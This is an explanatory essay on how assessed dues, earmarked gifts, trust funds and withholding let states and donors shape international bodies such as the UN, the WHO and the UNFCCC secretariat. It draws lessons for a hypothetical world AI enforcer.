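# How funding gives states and donors influence over international authorities, and what that implies for a world AI enforcer

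## How are international bodies paid for, and what can a payer decide?

International organisations are bodies that states create by treaty to do work that none of them does well alone, such as agreeing health standards or checking that nuclear material stays in civilian use. Hardly any of them can tax, so they rely on money from governments and, increasingly, on gifts from foundations and firms. A payer that can choose, delay or stop its payments can often change what the organisation does. Even the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, went to philanthropies to top up its budget, as the law professor Daugirdas notes in *Funding Global Governance*. The same dependence would matter for any authority that states create in future, including a world AI enforcer, a hypothetical international body that could inspect AI development and act against what a treaty forbids.

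### Where the money comes from

An assessed contribution is a membership fee that a state owes under an organisation's founding treaty. A formula sets the amount. A voluntary contribution is money that a state, foundation or firm chooses to give and may stop giving. According to the advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2026), voluntary money makes up nearly three quarters of the UN's funding. The share is higher in some bodies. Daugirdas (2021) put it at over 80 per cent for the World Health Organization and over 97 per cent for the International Organization for Migration.

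Either sort can be flexible funding, which the organisation may spend on any part of its approved programme. Earmarked funding is voluntary money that the organisation may spend only on a purpose, place or project the donor has named. A trust fund is a separate account that an organisation holds for donors under its own rules. Some bodies also charge fees, and development banks start with capital that their members pay in.

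| Kind of money | Who sets the amount | Who decides the spending | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contribution | All members together, by formula | All members together, in the regular budget | Any member, by breaking its duty to pay |
| Flexible voluntary contribution | The donor | The organisation, within its approved programme | The donor |
| Earmarked contribution | The donor | The donor, in outline; staff fill in the rest | The donor |
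| Trust fund | The donors who pay in | Often a committee on which donors sit | The donors, by not refilling it |
| Fees and levies | Members set the tariff, and demand does the rest | Members, through the budget | Users who go elsewhere, or members who cut the tariff |
| Paid-in capital | Members, when they buy shares | A board, where votes usually follow shares | No single member, once it has paid |

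Members approve the regular budget together and pay for it mainly through assessed contributions. At the UN, the secretary-general proposes the budget, a committee of 21 budget specialists examines it, and all 193 member states settle it in the Fifth Committee of the General Assembly. No payer can buy a place in it for a particular item, but members do fight over what it includes. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for the posts at stake, describes years of effort by China and Russia to cut human rights staff through these negotiations, and unsuccessful attempts by the United States, Israel and a few European governments to defund an inquiry into abuses in Israel and Palestine. A large payer that wants something removed from the regular budget still has to persuade other members.

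UN members are legally required to pay their shares. When the General Assembly last set those shares, it urged all members to pay in full, on time and "without imposing conditions". The penalty for not paying is weak. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears (overdue assessed contributions) reach two full years' worth. It keeps any vote it has in the Security Council, and a small part payment is enough to prevent the loss of its General Assembly vote.

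Donors prefer earmarks for ordinary reasons. They can back the projects they think are most likely to work, and governments find a named project easier to defend before the legislature that approves the money. Some conditions go further than choosing a project. Daugirdas reports that donor states have tried to stop the World Health Organization from spending their gifts in countries under their own sanctions, or have made a gift depend on hiring their nationals. She also writes that, if nothing checks earmarking, the programme becomes a collection of projects that individual donors like, and the governing body that formally sets priorities has little say over them.

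A trust fund can move spending decisions outside the host organisation's governing bodies. The World Bank holds the money of the Global Concessional Financing Facility, which lowers the cost of loans to middle-income countries that shelter many refugees, but the facility's steering committee decides how to allocate it. According to the World Bank's *GCFF Trustee Report* (2026), the Bank held $128.1 million in unrestricted funds for the facility at the end of 2025. About $47 million of that was already promised and awaiting transfer, and the remaining $81.2 million was available for the committee to allocate.

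Organisations funded by fees or capital don't have to ask governments for money every year. The World Intellectual Property Organization, for instance, lives mostly on what applicants pay to file patents and trademarks internationally. In a development bank, members buy shares and pay part of the price in cash. The bank uses the full price to back its borrowing and lending, and covers its costs from the interest. An unhappy shareholder can refuse the next increase in capital, which slows the bank's growth, but the money it has already paid keeps earning income for the bank.

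### The scale of assessments, and one country's bill

The scale of assessments is the table of percentages that fixes each member's share of the assessed budget. The General Assembly revises the UN's scale every three years on the principle that members should pay roughly according to their capacity. The version now in force, in the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), covers 2025 to 2027. The calculation runs like this:

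1. Take each country's gross national income and convert it into dollars, normally at market exchange rates. Average it over three years and, separately, over six, so that one boom or slump does not swing the result.
2. For poorer countries with foreign debt, subtract an allowance for the debt.
3. For countries whose income per head is below the average of all members, cut the counted income by 80 per cent of the gap. A country at half the average is 50 per cent short, so it gets 40 per cent off. Members above the average absorb what the discount removes.
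4. Raise any share below 0.001 per cent to that floor.
5. Lower the share of any least developed country (the UN's category for the poorest members) to 0.01 per cent if it comes out higher.
6. Cut any share above 22 per cent to 22, and spread the excess over other members.

The results for the two averaging periods, averaged in turn, give the final percentage.

Australia, for example, has an income per head well above the average, so neither discount applies, and its share falls between the floor and the ceiling. Its rate is 2.040 per cent, or about $70.4 million of the $3.45 billion regular budget for 2026. Its bill was a little smaller because the UN sets credits against each member's share. The United Nations (2026) lists a net assessment of $65,309,876, which Australia paid on 4 February, four days before the deadline. Bangladesh was on the list of least developed countries when the Assembly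 adopted the scale, and its rate is that group's maximum, 0.010 per cent. It owed $317,897.

The United States pays 22 per cent of the regular budget and China 20.004 per cent, 42 per cent between them, while more than two dozen members owe the minimum of about $32,000 each. The 22 per cent ceiling lowers the richest member's bill, and it also limits how much of the budget any one government can take away.

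Other bodies copy the UN's scale of contributions. The migration organisation has fully matched its scale to the UN's since 2009 (IOM 2024). The UN climate secretariat follows it too. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Countries Agree 10% Increase for UN Climate Budget* reports that China's share of the secretariat's core budget rose from 15 to 20 per cent for 2026–2027, with the United States at 22 per cent. Using the same scale saves each body from arguing over who owes what. It also means that a government that withdraws funding from international organisations in general removes about the same share of many budgets at once.

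### Directing, interrupting, leaving, and being anticipated

The power to direct is a payer's ability to choose what an organisation spends money on. The power to interrupt is its ability to stop the organisation's work by withholding money. Payers often have both, as the donor of a yearly earmarked grant does. A government that gives flexible money has no say over how it is spent, but can still halt the work by ending its payments. Donors who have just filled a trust fund can keep allocating the money through the committee, but have nothing to cut off until the fund runs low.

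A member can interrupt an international body's funding by paying late, without refusing to pay. China paid its 2024 UN dues in full on 27 December of that year and its 2025 dues on 29 October. In 2026 its $641 million arrived on 1 September, so the UN went without a fifth of its regular budget for eight months. China was not formally withholding the money. Withholding means deliberately not paying assessed contributions, usually to obtain a change, and nothing in the record shows that China wanted one.

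A payer can also influence work it does not fund by threatening to withhold money from other work. In 2016 the UN included the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen on its published list of parties to armed conflicts that commit grave violations against children. Saudi Arabia threatened to cut its funding for counterterrorism and humanitarian relief programmes unless the coalition was removed. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon removed it and, unusually, admitted that he had weighed "the very real prospect that millions of other children would suffer grievously". Secure funding for the people who compiled the list would not have protected it, because the threat was to relief programmes elsewhere in the UN.

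A member can also leave. Leaving ends its duty to pay for later years but also its vote on the budget, so threatening to leave is generally more useful to a government than leaving. Some governments still choose to leave. In January 2026 the United States announced its withdrawal from 66 organisations and other entities, more than half of them affiliated with the UN.

The remaining route requires no action by the payer. Staff who know where their salaries come from may hold back criticism without being asked. Daugirdas thinks work that judges member states is especially exposed to this, and more so when there are fewer donors. Her example is the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, which drew more than 80 per cent of its budget from Qatar and Saudi Arabia and had only eight of its 150-odd posts on the regular budget. Commentators have blamed this reliance for the office's reluctance to raise human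 rights abuses in states' counterterrorism work. They may be right, but the evidence is only that the office says little, and an office whose job is to help governments with counterterrorism has other reasons to avoid criticizing them. Because self-censorship leaves no record of pressure, it is the hardest of these influences to prove and probably the easiest to underestimate.

### Why states hand over tasks and then want them back

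Political scientists argue that governments that want control still pay international bodies because those bodies have people who know how to do the work. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) sets out this argument for development aid. The World Bank has run projects ranging from primary schooling in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to filters for Chinese coal plants, and few aid ministries could keep specialists in both. Pooling the money lets many governments share one expert staff.

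Governments give up some control when they delegate work to an international organisation. The staff need room to use their judgement, or their expertise is wasted. The many governments that pay want different things, so they seldom agree on when to discipline the staff. The staff also know more than the governments do, so they can choose what to stress in the papers the governments rely on. Under the traditional arrangement, a donor accepted this loss of control and let the organisation spend the money as it saw fit.

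Earmarking gives the donor back some control. The donor still uses the organisation's experts, but it picks the country and the subject and requires reports on its own money. It can also show its parliament what that money bought, which it cannot do with money paid into a common pool. Heinzel and colleagues link the rise of earmarking to the end of the Cold War, after which donors' aims diverged and auditors at home grew more demanding. The organisations, short of funds and competing with one another, readily accepted. Earmarked money rose from almost nothing in 1990 to about half of development organisations' resources in 2020.

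Core funding stayed roughly level over the same thirty years, so the earmarked money mostly came on top of it. This is the best argument for earmarking, because the organisation can do its basic work as well as the projects donors favour. The argument holds as long as the core budget pays for the basic work. If an organisation comes to pay for its essential duties out of gifts, each donor gains influence over those duties, even if total funding is generous.

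### Share, substitutes and reserves

A body is financially independent if it can carry out its core duties even when any one payer stops paying. This depends partly on how large each payer's share is compared with the body's reserves. If Australia paid nothing for a year, the UN would be short by $65 million. The UN's reserve for such gaps, the Working Capital Fund, could cover that nearly four times over, since a United Nations notice to members put it at $250 million for 2025. If the United States paid nothing, the gap would be about $759 million, three times the reserve. The whole fund would cover less than four weeks of spending under the 2026 budget, and members pay into it on the same scale as their dues. The UN's cash trouble therefore follows one government's decisions. India's delegate told the Fifth Committee in October 2026 that a single member owed over 90 per cent of the $1.46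 billion in regular-budget arrears, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026).

The UN's rules long made saving difficult. The UN had to credit unspent budget money to its members, even when the money was unspent because members had never paid it. On 30 June 2026, the General Assembly suspended that part of the rule for a four-year trial.

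A large payer matters less when someone else can replace its money, which depends on the size of the sum as well as the percentage. The United States owes 22 per cent of the climate secretariat's core budget, the same share as at the UN, but this comes to only about EUR 9 million a year. In January 2025, after President Trump ordered a halt to contributions, Michael Bloomberg promised that his philanthropy and other climate funders would cover it, as Climate Home News' *After Trump's pullback, Bloomberg promises to fill US funding gap* reported. Nobody has made such an offer for the $759 million. A payer may also try to stop others from replacing its money. Human Rights Watch lists a bar on China paying into a discretionary fund among the reforms that the Trump administration has demanded of the UN.

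### Two accounts at the climate secretariat

The secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) keeps the assessed contributions that fund its core budget separate from voluntary contributions for projects, which go into a trust fund for supplementary activities. The UNFCCC (2026) reported in May that, for 2024–2025, the core budget of EUR 74.1 million was fully funded, while the trust fund had received EUR 130.2 million of the EUR 215.6 million its projects needed, or 60 per cent.

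The core budget was fully funded even though many governments were behind on their dues late in the period. The total counts interest and unspent money from earlier years, and this carried-over money covered the shortfall. The UNFCCC's *Status of contributions and fees as at 17 October 2025* (2025) shows that 136 Parties, as the treaty's members are called, had still not paid that year's dues in full, and that EUR 10.5 million of EUR 37.1 million was outstanding. The 60 per cent figure measures gifts against a list of needs that the Parties "take note" of without undertaking to pay for them, so one would expect part of the list to go unfunded. The figure also includes money meant for 2026 and later.

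Donors funded some projects much more fully than others. The largest, a EUR 40.7 million programme for climate solutions with governments and non-state actors, received 88 per cent of its budget, which was more than a quarter of all the money received. Technical reviews of countries' reports on their own climate action received 31 per cent of their EUR 18.3 million budget. Support for the committees that deal with compliance received 44 per cent, and legal training for young negotiators, officials and legislators received 2 per cent. The core budget may also pay for some of the reviews, so the low figure does not show that they stopped. Still, the projects that donors left short included the work in which the secretariat comes closest to checking on its own members.

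The next accounts show the same preferences and a less well-funded core budget. By 30 June 2026, the 2026 core budget was 67 per cent funded and the supplementary fund for 2026–2027 was 54 per cent funded, according to figures the UNFCCC (2026) published in September. Those are mid-year figures and will rise. Within the supplementary fund, a programme on carbon pricing and market mechanisms had 164 per cent of its budget, while the project that supports the Paris Agreement's compliance committee had 17 per cent. Only about EUR 3.3 million of unearmarked gifts remained for the head of the secretariat to allocate. The UNFCCC's *Status of contributions and fees as at 15 May 2026* (2026) lists EUR 15.8 million owed for earlier years, up from EUR 6.1 million the previous October. Part of the rise is unpaid 2025 dues, which did not yet count as debt from earlier years in October.

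To protect its cash, the UNFCCC secretariat moved some activities that it classes as essential or recurring out of the core budget and paid for them with EUR 6.9 million from a non-state donor, which no treaty obliges to give again. It cited unpaid dues and the expected loss of income from a Party's withdrawal. By the end of August 2026, the supplementary fund had taken in $37.0 million that year, according to the UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026). Bloomberg Philanthropies gave $12.05 million of it, nearly twice as much as Germany, the largest state donor, and four foundations together gave just over half.

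## What has earmarked money done to the World Health Organization?

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the UN's health agency. Its 194 member states approve its programme and budget at the yearly World Health Assembly, where each has one vote. The founders wanted members to pay for the programme through assessed contributions, based on each member's wealth and population. In the early 1970s these contributions still supplied about three quarters of the WHO's income. They now supply less than a fifth, and donors have earmarked most of the rest.

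### How the dues shrank

Members began the decline themselves by freezing their dues. According to *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization* (Reddy, Mazhar and Lencucha, 2018), the Assembly adopted a policy of zero real growth in the early 1980s, which let dues rise only to keep up with inflation and exchange rates, and moved in 1993 to zero nominal growth, which removed those adjustments too. At 3 per cent inflation, for instance, a fixed sum loses about a quarter of its buying power in ten years.

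Gifts replaced the lost money and kept growing, and by the early 1990s they exceeded dues. The WHO's constitution lets it accept gifts as long as their conditions fit its aims and policies. Reddy and colleagues put dues at 46 per cent of the budget in 1990 and 21 per cent in 2016–17. In *Flexibly funding WHO?*, Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer (2023) used the WHO's published accounts and found that dues fell from 25 per cent of the budget in 2010–11 to 12 per cent in 2020–21.

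The last of these figures depends on which total is used. For the WHO's two-year budget of 2020–21, dues came to about $957 million, or 16 per cent of the $5.84 billion that members had approved. Donors then sent so much money for Covid-19 that the WHO received $8.0 billion, and dues were only 12 per cent of that. The pandemic exaggerated the fall, but the share had already been declining for thirty years.

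### Who gives, and on what terms

The WHO reports that donors tied 87 per cent of their voluntary contributions in 2022–23 to a particular programme and deadline. Another 6 per cent was "thematic" money, for which the donor names a broad field and the WHO decides how to spend it within that field. Only the remaining 6.6 per cent was fully flexible, and the amount of flexible funding is erratic. Iwunna and colleagues found that it fell from $235 million in 2010–11 to $148 million in 2016–17, then rose to $285 million in 2020–21.

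Reddy and colleagues report that 20 contributors paid for three quarters of the WHO's programme budget. Between 2010 and 2021 the United States gave the most voluntary money, followed by the Gates Foundation and the United Kingdom, though Germany gave more than any of them in 2020 and 2021. The Gates Foundation supplied 9.5 per cent of the WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023, according to BMJ Group. Drug companies and their foundations give under 2 per cent of voluntary contributions, but in 2016 they gave more than all the governments of Latin America, South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, eastern Europe and Central Asia combined.

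Since 2014 the World Health Assembly has approved the WHO's entire budget, including the part paid for by donations. Before that, it controlled only the spending of members' dues. Donors therefore choose among kinds of work that members have already approved, and work that no donor chooses is left short of money. Earmarks influence the WHO mainly through this choice, which changes how much work gets done on each official priority but not the list of priorities itself.

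Earmarking also takes up staff time. The WHO signed 1,300 separate agreements for voluntary money in 2021 alone, and Iwunna and colleagues note that staff must spend a growing share of their time looking after donors. The WHO takes a levy from gifts to cover overheads and may charge up to 35 per cent, but Reddy and colleagues warn that raising the levy could send donors to other organisations.

Polio shows how money for a favoured project can come to support much of the organisation around it. In May 2017 members noted "with great concern" how far the WHO relied on money from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership trying to wipe out the disease. They asked the director-general for a plan to protect the WHO's key assets when that money runs down. The initiative is meant to close once polio is eradicated, so the faster it succeeds, the sooner the WHO must find other funding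 for whatever the polio money has supported.

### What the Gates Foundation paid for

The most detailed evidence on any one donor comes from *Who's leading WHO?*, a study that researchers at Queen Mary University of London published in *BMJ Global Health* in October 2025. They searched the foundation's public database of more than 36,000 grants and found all 640 that went to the WHO from 2000 to 2024. These were worth $5.5 billion, or 6.4 per cent of everything the foundation gave in those years. The researchers then added up the money by the disease, health issue or activity that each grant funded.

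The table combines figures from BMJ Group's summary and from *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. The rows overlap, so a grant for polio vaccination counts under polio, vaccines and infectious disease.

| Purpose of the grants | Amount, 2000–2024 | Share of $5.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
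| All infectious diseases | $4.5 billion | over 80% |
| Polio | $3.2 billion | almost 60% |
| Vaccine programmes and related projects | $2.9 billion | over 50% |
| Mosquito-borne diseases, mostly malaria | $296.9 million | 5.4% |
| Sexually transmitted infections, mostly HIV | $240.2 million | 4.4% |
| Nutrition | $70.7 million | 1.3% |
| Cervical cancer, mostly the HPV virus and its vaccines | $58.5 million | 1.1% |
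| Smoking | $51.8 million | 0.9% |
| Strengthening health systems | $37.4 million | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | $11.8 million | 0.2% |

BMJ Group adds that less than 1 per cent went to non-communicable diseases such as heart disease and cancer, which cause 74 per cent of deaths worldwide. The figure depends on how the grants are sorted. CIDRAP puts cervical cancer, smoking and nutrition under the same heading, and those three received $181 million, or 3.3 per cent. Either amount is far less than the money for polio. An earlier poster by Kennedy and Thakrar, covering 1998 to 2022, gave nearly the same proportions and recorded that the foundation had earmarked all its grants to the WHO.

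The study shows what the foundation paid for, but not what the WHO would have done without the money. The grant records don't show who proposed each project, and WHO staff may have written many of the proposals, knowing what the foundation liked. The largest item on the list, polio eradication, was also a goal that the WHO's members had committed themselves to in 1988, twelve years before the first grant in the data. A donor that picks one of the members' goals and funds it lavishly has certainly shaped the WHO's work, but it has not imposed a purpose from outside.

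One donor's list of gifts also does not show which parts of the WHO's programme lacked money. If other donors pay for health systems, the foundation's lack of interest in them does no harm. The researchers accept this, and say the harm falls on subjects that neither the foundation nor any other large donor wants to fund, each of which becomes a "pocket of poverty" in the budget. Measuring those pockets would require comparing every donor's gifts with what each part of the programme needed.

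In other respects the study may understate the foundation's influence, because it leaves out money that reaches the WHO indirectly. The foundation helps fund Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, and Gavi gives money to the WHO. The study also leaves out influence from money that never enters the WHO's accounts. Undark (2025) notes that the foundation has made grants to leading universities, including the one whose journalism programme publishes Undark, and to newsrooms such as NPR and *Der Spiegel*.

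The foundation told CIDRAP that governments should be mainly responsible for funding the WHO and that it hoped its own share would shrink. The WHO answered that its partnership with the foundation had saved millions of lives and that work on one disease can strengthen health systems more widely.

### Displaced work or added work?

Many scholars of global health argue that donors have displaced the priorities that members voted for. *Health systems frameworks in their political context*, a history of how international agencies came to think about health systems, argues that earmarked Western money distorted the WHO's agenda in the 1990s, when the organization was already losing prestige because of weak leadership and a falling budget.

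Some comparative evidence suggests that donors pull the WHO towards their own interests. *One step forward, one step sideways?*, an article on research into neglected diseases, reports that spending in the WHO's African and Western Pacific regions heavily favoured infectious disease. Voluntary money favoured it more than the regular budget, which members allocate together. But the regular budget favoured it too, so donors exaggerated a preference that members already had.

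The same article cites Shiffman's comparison of what 42 major donors gave for each of 20 infectious diseases between 1996 and 2003 with the harm each disease did. He measured harm in disability-adjusted life years, which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend in poor health. Donors gave almost $2,500 for each such year lost to polio and 58 cents for each year lost to acute respiratory infections. Part of the gap arises because polio was nearly eradicated, so the spending on it was divided among few remaining cases. Still, it's hard to believe that a committee allocating the money by need would have arrived at a ratio of four thousand to one.

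An opposing argument is that member states underfunded the WHO and donors filled the gap. Björn Kümmel, who led the members' working group on the WHO's finances, told Health Policy Watch that governments kept adding tasks through Assembly resolutions while dues provided only 17 per cent of the budget. Margaret Chan, a former director-general, complained in 2011 that members did not behave like shareholders with a stake in the organisation's success, and said it was hard to persuade parliaments to approve higher funding. Some governments preferred voluntary contributions. The United States argued for more of them, and health ministers from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa discussed in 2011 how poorer countries could increase theirs.

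On this view, earmarked money paid for work that nobody would otherwise have done. The WHO's growth supports this. *Who Sets the Global Health Research Agenda?*, an article from 2012, reports that the programme budget had doubled in fifteen years while the Assembly held dues flat. Without earmarks, the WHO would presumably have had the same dues and been much smaller. The Queen Mary researchers criticise what the foundation's money has done, but they largely agree about who is to blame. They say members forced the WHO to rely on that money by refusing for four decades to raise dues in line with its needs.

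The two arguments are more compatible than their advocates suggest, because the same rich governments resisted higher dues and gave voluntary money eagerly. The United States owed the largest share of dues, gave the most voluntary money and argued for more voluntary funding. A government that can choose which projects its gifts support has little reason to accept higher dues for work it cannot choose. Voluntary funding therefore probably helped keep the freeze on dues in place, even though the freeze came first. The extra money also did little for the WHO's permanent duties. In 2020–21 donors gave about $2.2 billion more than the approved budget, and Iwunna and colleagues found that none of the increase went to the base programmes, the part of the budget that covers those duties.

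How much control members lose also depends on their rules for gifts. In *Financing the World Health Organization*, Daugirdas and Burci, who interviewed 20 current and former WHO officials, argue that gifts undermine members' collective decisions less when an organisation more closely regulates what donors may fund and how they may offer the money. One such rule is that the Assembly approves the whole budget. Another is the framework the WHO adopted in 2016 for its dealings with foundations, firms and other outside bodies. Third World Resurgence, an advocacy magazine, calls the framework largely toothless because it treats these bodies alike, even though a handful of them control most of the money. The WHO can also enforce such rules more easily on donors it depends on less.

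### Did fear for its budget slow the warnings about Covid-19?

Some critics go further and claim that the WHO held back its warnings about Covid-19 to protect its income. The charge usually concerns China. On 22 and 23 January 2020 the WHO's committee of outside experts split over whether the outbreak was an international emergency. Over the following week the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, publicly praised China's response, and on 30 January he declared an emergency.

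China's contributions gave it little financial leverage over the WHO. The World Bank classed China as an upper-middle-income country, and according to Iwunna and colleagues, that whole group gave 2 per cent of governments' voluntary contributions in 2018 and 3 per cent in 2019. China's dues were larger, at 12 per cent of the assessed total, but they came to about $115 million over two years, or 2 per cent of the approved budget. If money had decided whom the WHO's leaders worried about, they would have worried about the United States, Britain and the Gates Foundation long before China.

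The WHO may even have had a financial incentive to raise the alarm early, because emergencies bring in donations, such as the extra $2.2 billion. Officials could not have counted on that sum in January 2020, but they had raised money for outbreaks before.

A likelier explanation is that the WHO depended on China for information. It has no power to enter a country or demand data, so a government that feels insulted can stop sharing information. In June 2020 the Associated Press reported on recordings of internal meetings in which WHO officials complained that China was sharing too little, while in public the organisation praised it, apparently to keep the information coming. Money may have played a part, but the need for access explains both the public praise and the private complaints better than a bill equal to 2 per cent of the budget does.

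Money came into the dispute later, in April 2020, when President Trump suspended US funding and accused the WHO of favouring China. Germany gave more, partly in response, and so became the largest voluntary donor that year. The episode showed that the biggest funder could punish the WHO after the event, but also that another rich government might step in during a pandemic.

### Raising the dues, and a new way of asking for gifts

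In May 2022 the Assembly agreed to undo part of the freeze. Dues should rise from 22 per cent of the base budget in 2020–21 to 50 per cent, by 2028–29 if possible and by 2030–31 at the latest. This would raise them from $957 million to $2,182 million for each two-year period. CIDRAP's starting figure of 16 per cent is the share of dues in the whole approved budget for 2020–21.

The target was a compromise. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic response had recommended that dues cover two thirds of the base budget, and the WHO's own oversight committee thought they could cover all of it. The target is a fixed sum based on the 2022–23 base budget, so inflation will reduce its real value, and it excludes polio and emergency appeals, which donors fund generously. The target of $2,182 million would be 32 per cent of the WHO's whole budget of $6.8 billion for 2024–25.

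Members have since raised dues by 20 per cent for 2024–25 and by another 20 per cent for 2026–27. This brings the total to about $1.38 billion, a little over a third of the way from the old level to the target. Iwunna and colleagues, writing before the first increase took effect, welcomed the plan but thought it missed the cause of the problem. They argued that donors will keep earmarking as long as they gain more from earmarked gifts than from flexible ones, and that higher dues do not change this. They admit that their evidence on donors' motives is thin, because hardly anyone has interviewed donors about why they earmark.

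The WHO has also tried to change the kind of gifts it receives. In May 2024 it launched an investment round, a campaign to collect pledges for several years at once. It wanted more donors, and money that was easier to predict and came with fewer restrictions. *WHO's 'Investment Round'* (De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng, 2024) puts the goal at $7.1 billion and traces the method to Gavi and the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Both raise money in cycles called replenishments.

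Critics object that raising money through pledging events strengthens donors. Poor and rich countries have equal votes in the Assembly, but only donors have anything to offer at a pledging event, and an organisation that needs their pledges has reason to write its plans around their interests. *The landscape of public-private partnerships in global health governance* warns that countries that don't give may lose influence if donors earmark their pledges for favoured diseases, or if the WHO designs its appeal to please donors. Iwunna and colleagues expected a replenishment to leave the WHO dependent on the same few donors, and feared that it would pass decisions to funders outside the UN system.

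If the WHO gets the flexible money it asked for, the objection is weaker, because donors can no longer direct how that money is spent. A government could still interrupt the funding by not renewing its four-year pledge.

In 2020 the WHO Foundation, a legally independent charity in Geneva, began to raise money from rich individuals and companies that the WHO is not allowed to approach. According to *Who funds the WHO Foundation?*, Tedros said it would increase the WHO's unearmarked funding. By the end of 2023 the foundation had disclosed $82.8 million in donations, with 48 per cent of that sum from anonymous donors who gave more than $100,000. This is small next to the WHO's budget, but members cannot judge the influence of donors they can't identify.

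### The American exit

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO. He blamed the WHO's handling of Covid-19 and also complained that China, with a far larger population, contributed nearly 90 per cent less than the United States. Most of that gap came from voluntary US contributions. The exit took effect on 22 January 2026, after a year's notice.

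The United States left the WHO without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw on a year's notice, provided the country met its financial obligations for the current year. The WHO had no practical way to enforce that condition, since losing its vote would not matter to a government that was leaving.

Dues were only part of the loss. CIDRAP cites figures from the health research group KFF that put total US contributions at between $163 million and $816 million a year over the previous decade. The upper figure roughly equals a year and a half of dues from all members. The range comes from voluntary contributions, because dues hardly changed.

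The American exit also undid much of the rise in dues. The two increases should bring in about $420 million more for 2026–27 than the old level did, but the United States would have paid 22 per cent of the new total, or about $300 million. Unless other members take over that share, the WHO will lose nearly three quarters of what the reform has gained so far.

The WHO proposed a base budget of $5.3 billion for 2026–27, but its members approved $4.2 billion. During 2025 it reported that it was nearly $1.9 billion short of that smaller sum, with a further deficit of $600 million to the end of the year, according to Third World Resurgence. It planned to cut more than 2,000 posts, nearly a quarter of its workforce, by the middle of 2026. *Pandora's box* (2025), a commentary in a psychiatry journal, reports that the WHO also narrowed its work to core functions and adjusted the targets of its programme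 for 2025 to 2028. In the same commentary Tedros asks how the WHO can serve the whole world on the budget of one hospital in a mid-sized European city. Years earlier, scholars had compared the WHO's budget with that of Geneva's university hospital.

Other payers covered part of the loss. Members accepted the second rise in dues in May 2025, knowing that the largest payer, the United States, was leaving. China promised $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, which is less than the United States gave in any year of the past decade. China's weight in the WHO still grows, because the WHO bases each member's share of dues on the UN's scale, and the American exit makes China the largest payer.

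The Gates Foundation did little to fill the gap. Devex, a news service on international development, lists the WHO as the foundation's largest grantee in 2025, with 38 grants worth $258.6 million. That is a little above the average of $220 million a year for 2000 to 2024, and well below the $376 million a year that the WHO recorded from the foundation in 2020–21. Grants and receipts don't fall in the same years, so the comparison with 2020–21 is rough. The money was also earmarked, as usual. The largest grant, $60 million, was for ending the spread of a variant of the polio virus.

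The WHO absorbed much of the loss of US funding by doing less. The US withdrawal still left a gap of $640 million in 2026, according to *Who Will Lead the World's Health Agency Next?*, a short Global Health Otherwise post that summarises an article in *The BMJ*. That article, by the journal's international editor, described the WHO's finances as strained in May, as the campaign to succeed Tedros began. His term ends in August 2027.

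In February 2026 the WHO's Executive Board, a smaller body that prepares the Assembly's work, agreed a mandate to reform how global health institutions fit together. Chatham House's *Global health reform cannot wait for a new world order* (2026) urges coalitions of middle powers, especially from the Global South, to lead that reform rather than leave it to the WHO's staff. Several of those countries could also afford to pay more. Upper-middle-income countries, which include Brazil and South Africa, had 27 per cent of the world's income in 2020 but supplied 3 per cent of governments' voluntary contributions to the WHO.

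## What has the United States gained by withholding its UN dues?

The United States left the WHO without paying the dues it owed, and lost its vote there. At the UN, it has usually stayed, kept its vote and withheld part of its dues until other members made concessions. It has done this on and off since the 1980s, so there is a long record of demands and results to compare.

### The duty to pay

Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly approves the UN's budget and members bear its expenses "as apportioned by the General Assembly". Under Article 19, a member two years behind on its dues loses its Assembly vote, although the Assembly may excuse one that could not pay for reasons beyond its control. Schaefer (2026), in *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*, told Congress that in 2025 the Assembly excused Bolivia and São Tomé and Príncipe but not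 Afghanistan, Ecuador or Venezuela. Brett Schaefer, a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues for withholding.

The first serious fight over these articles was about the peacekeeping troops the UN sent to Suez in 1956 and to the Congo in 1960. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either force, and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo. The Soviet government held that only the Security Council, where it had a veto, could authorize such forces and decide how to pay for them. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether members had to pay.

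In July 1962 the judges answered, by nine votes to five, that they did. They reasoned that Article 17 covers all the organisation's expenses, not just its office costs, and that spending counts as an expense if it serves one of the UN's purposes. They added that the Charter gives the Security Council primary but not sole responsibility for peace. The opinion was advisory, and the Assembly voted that December to accept it.

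The Soviet Union and France kept refusing to pay. When the Assembly met in December 1964, the Soviet Union and several of its allies had passed the two-year mark, and France passed it in January. The US government insisted that Article 19 applied, and many members feared that the Soviet Union would leave if it lost its vote. So the Assembly held almost no votes. For most of the session, members settled what they could in private consultations, and the president announced the results as agreed.

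In August 1965 the US ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, gave up the demand that members more than two years behind on their dues lose their vote. He added that if other members could make exceptions to the shared duty to pay, the United States reserved the same option when it had strong and compelling reasons. His statement did not change the Charter, so members still have a duty to pay. But governments had seen a great power fall that far behind and keep its vote, because the other members would rather tolerate its debt than risk its leaving.

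### Consensus on the budget, and Palme's alternative

In 1946 the United States paid nearly 40 per cent of the UN's budget. Members later lowered the ceiling on any one state's share to a third in the 1950s and to 25 per cent from 1974. By then most members were developing countries that paid very little and could outvote the countries that paid most.

In August 1985 Congress passed the Kassebaum–Solomon amendment, which cut the American payment to 20 per cent of the UN budget unless the UN gave large contributors more say over the budget. Its sponsors wanted budget votes to be proportional to payments. That would have required amending the UN Charter, and an amendment needs the approval of two thirds of all members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council.

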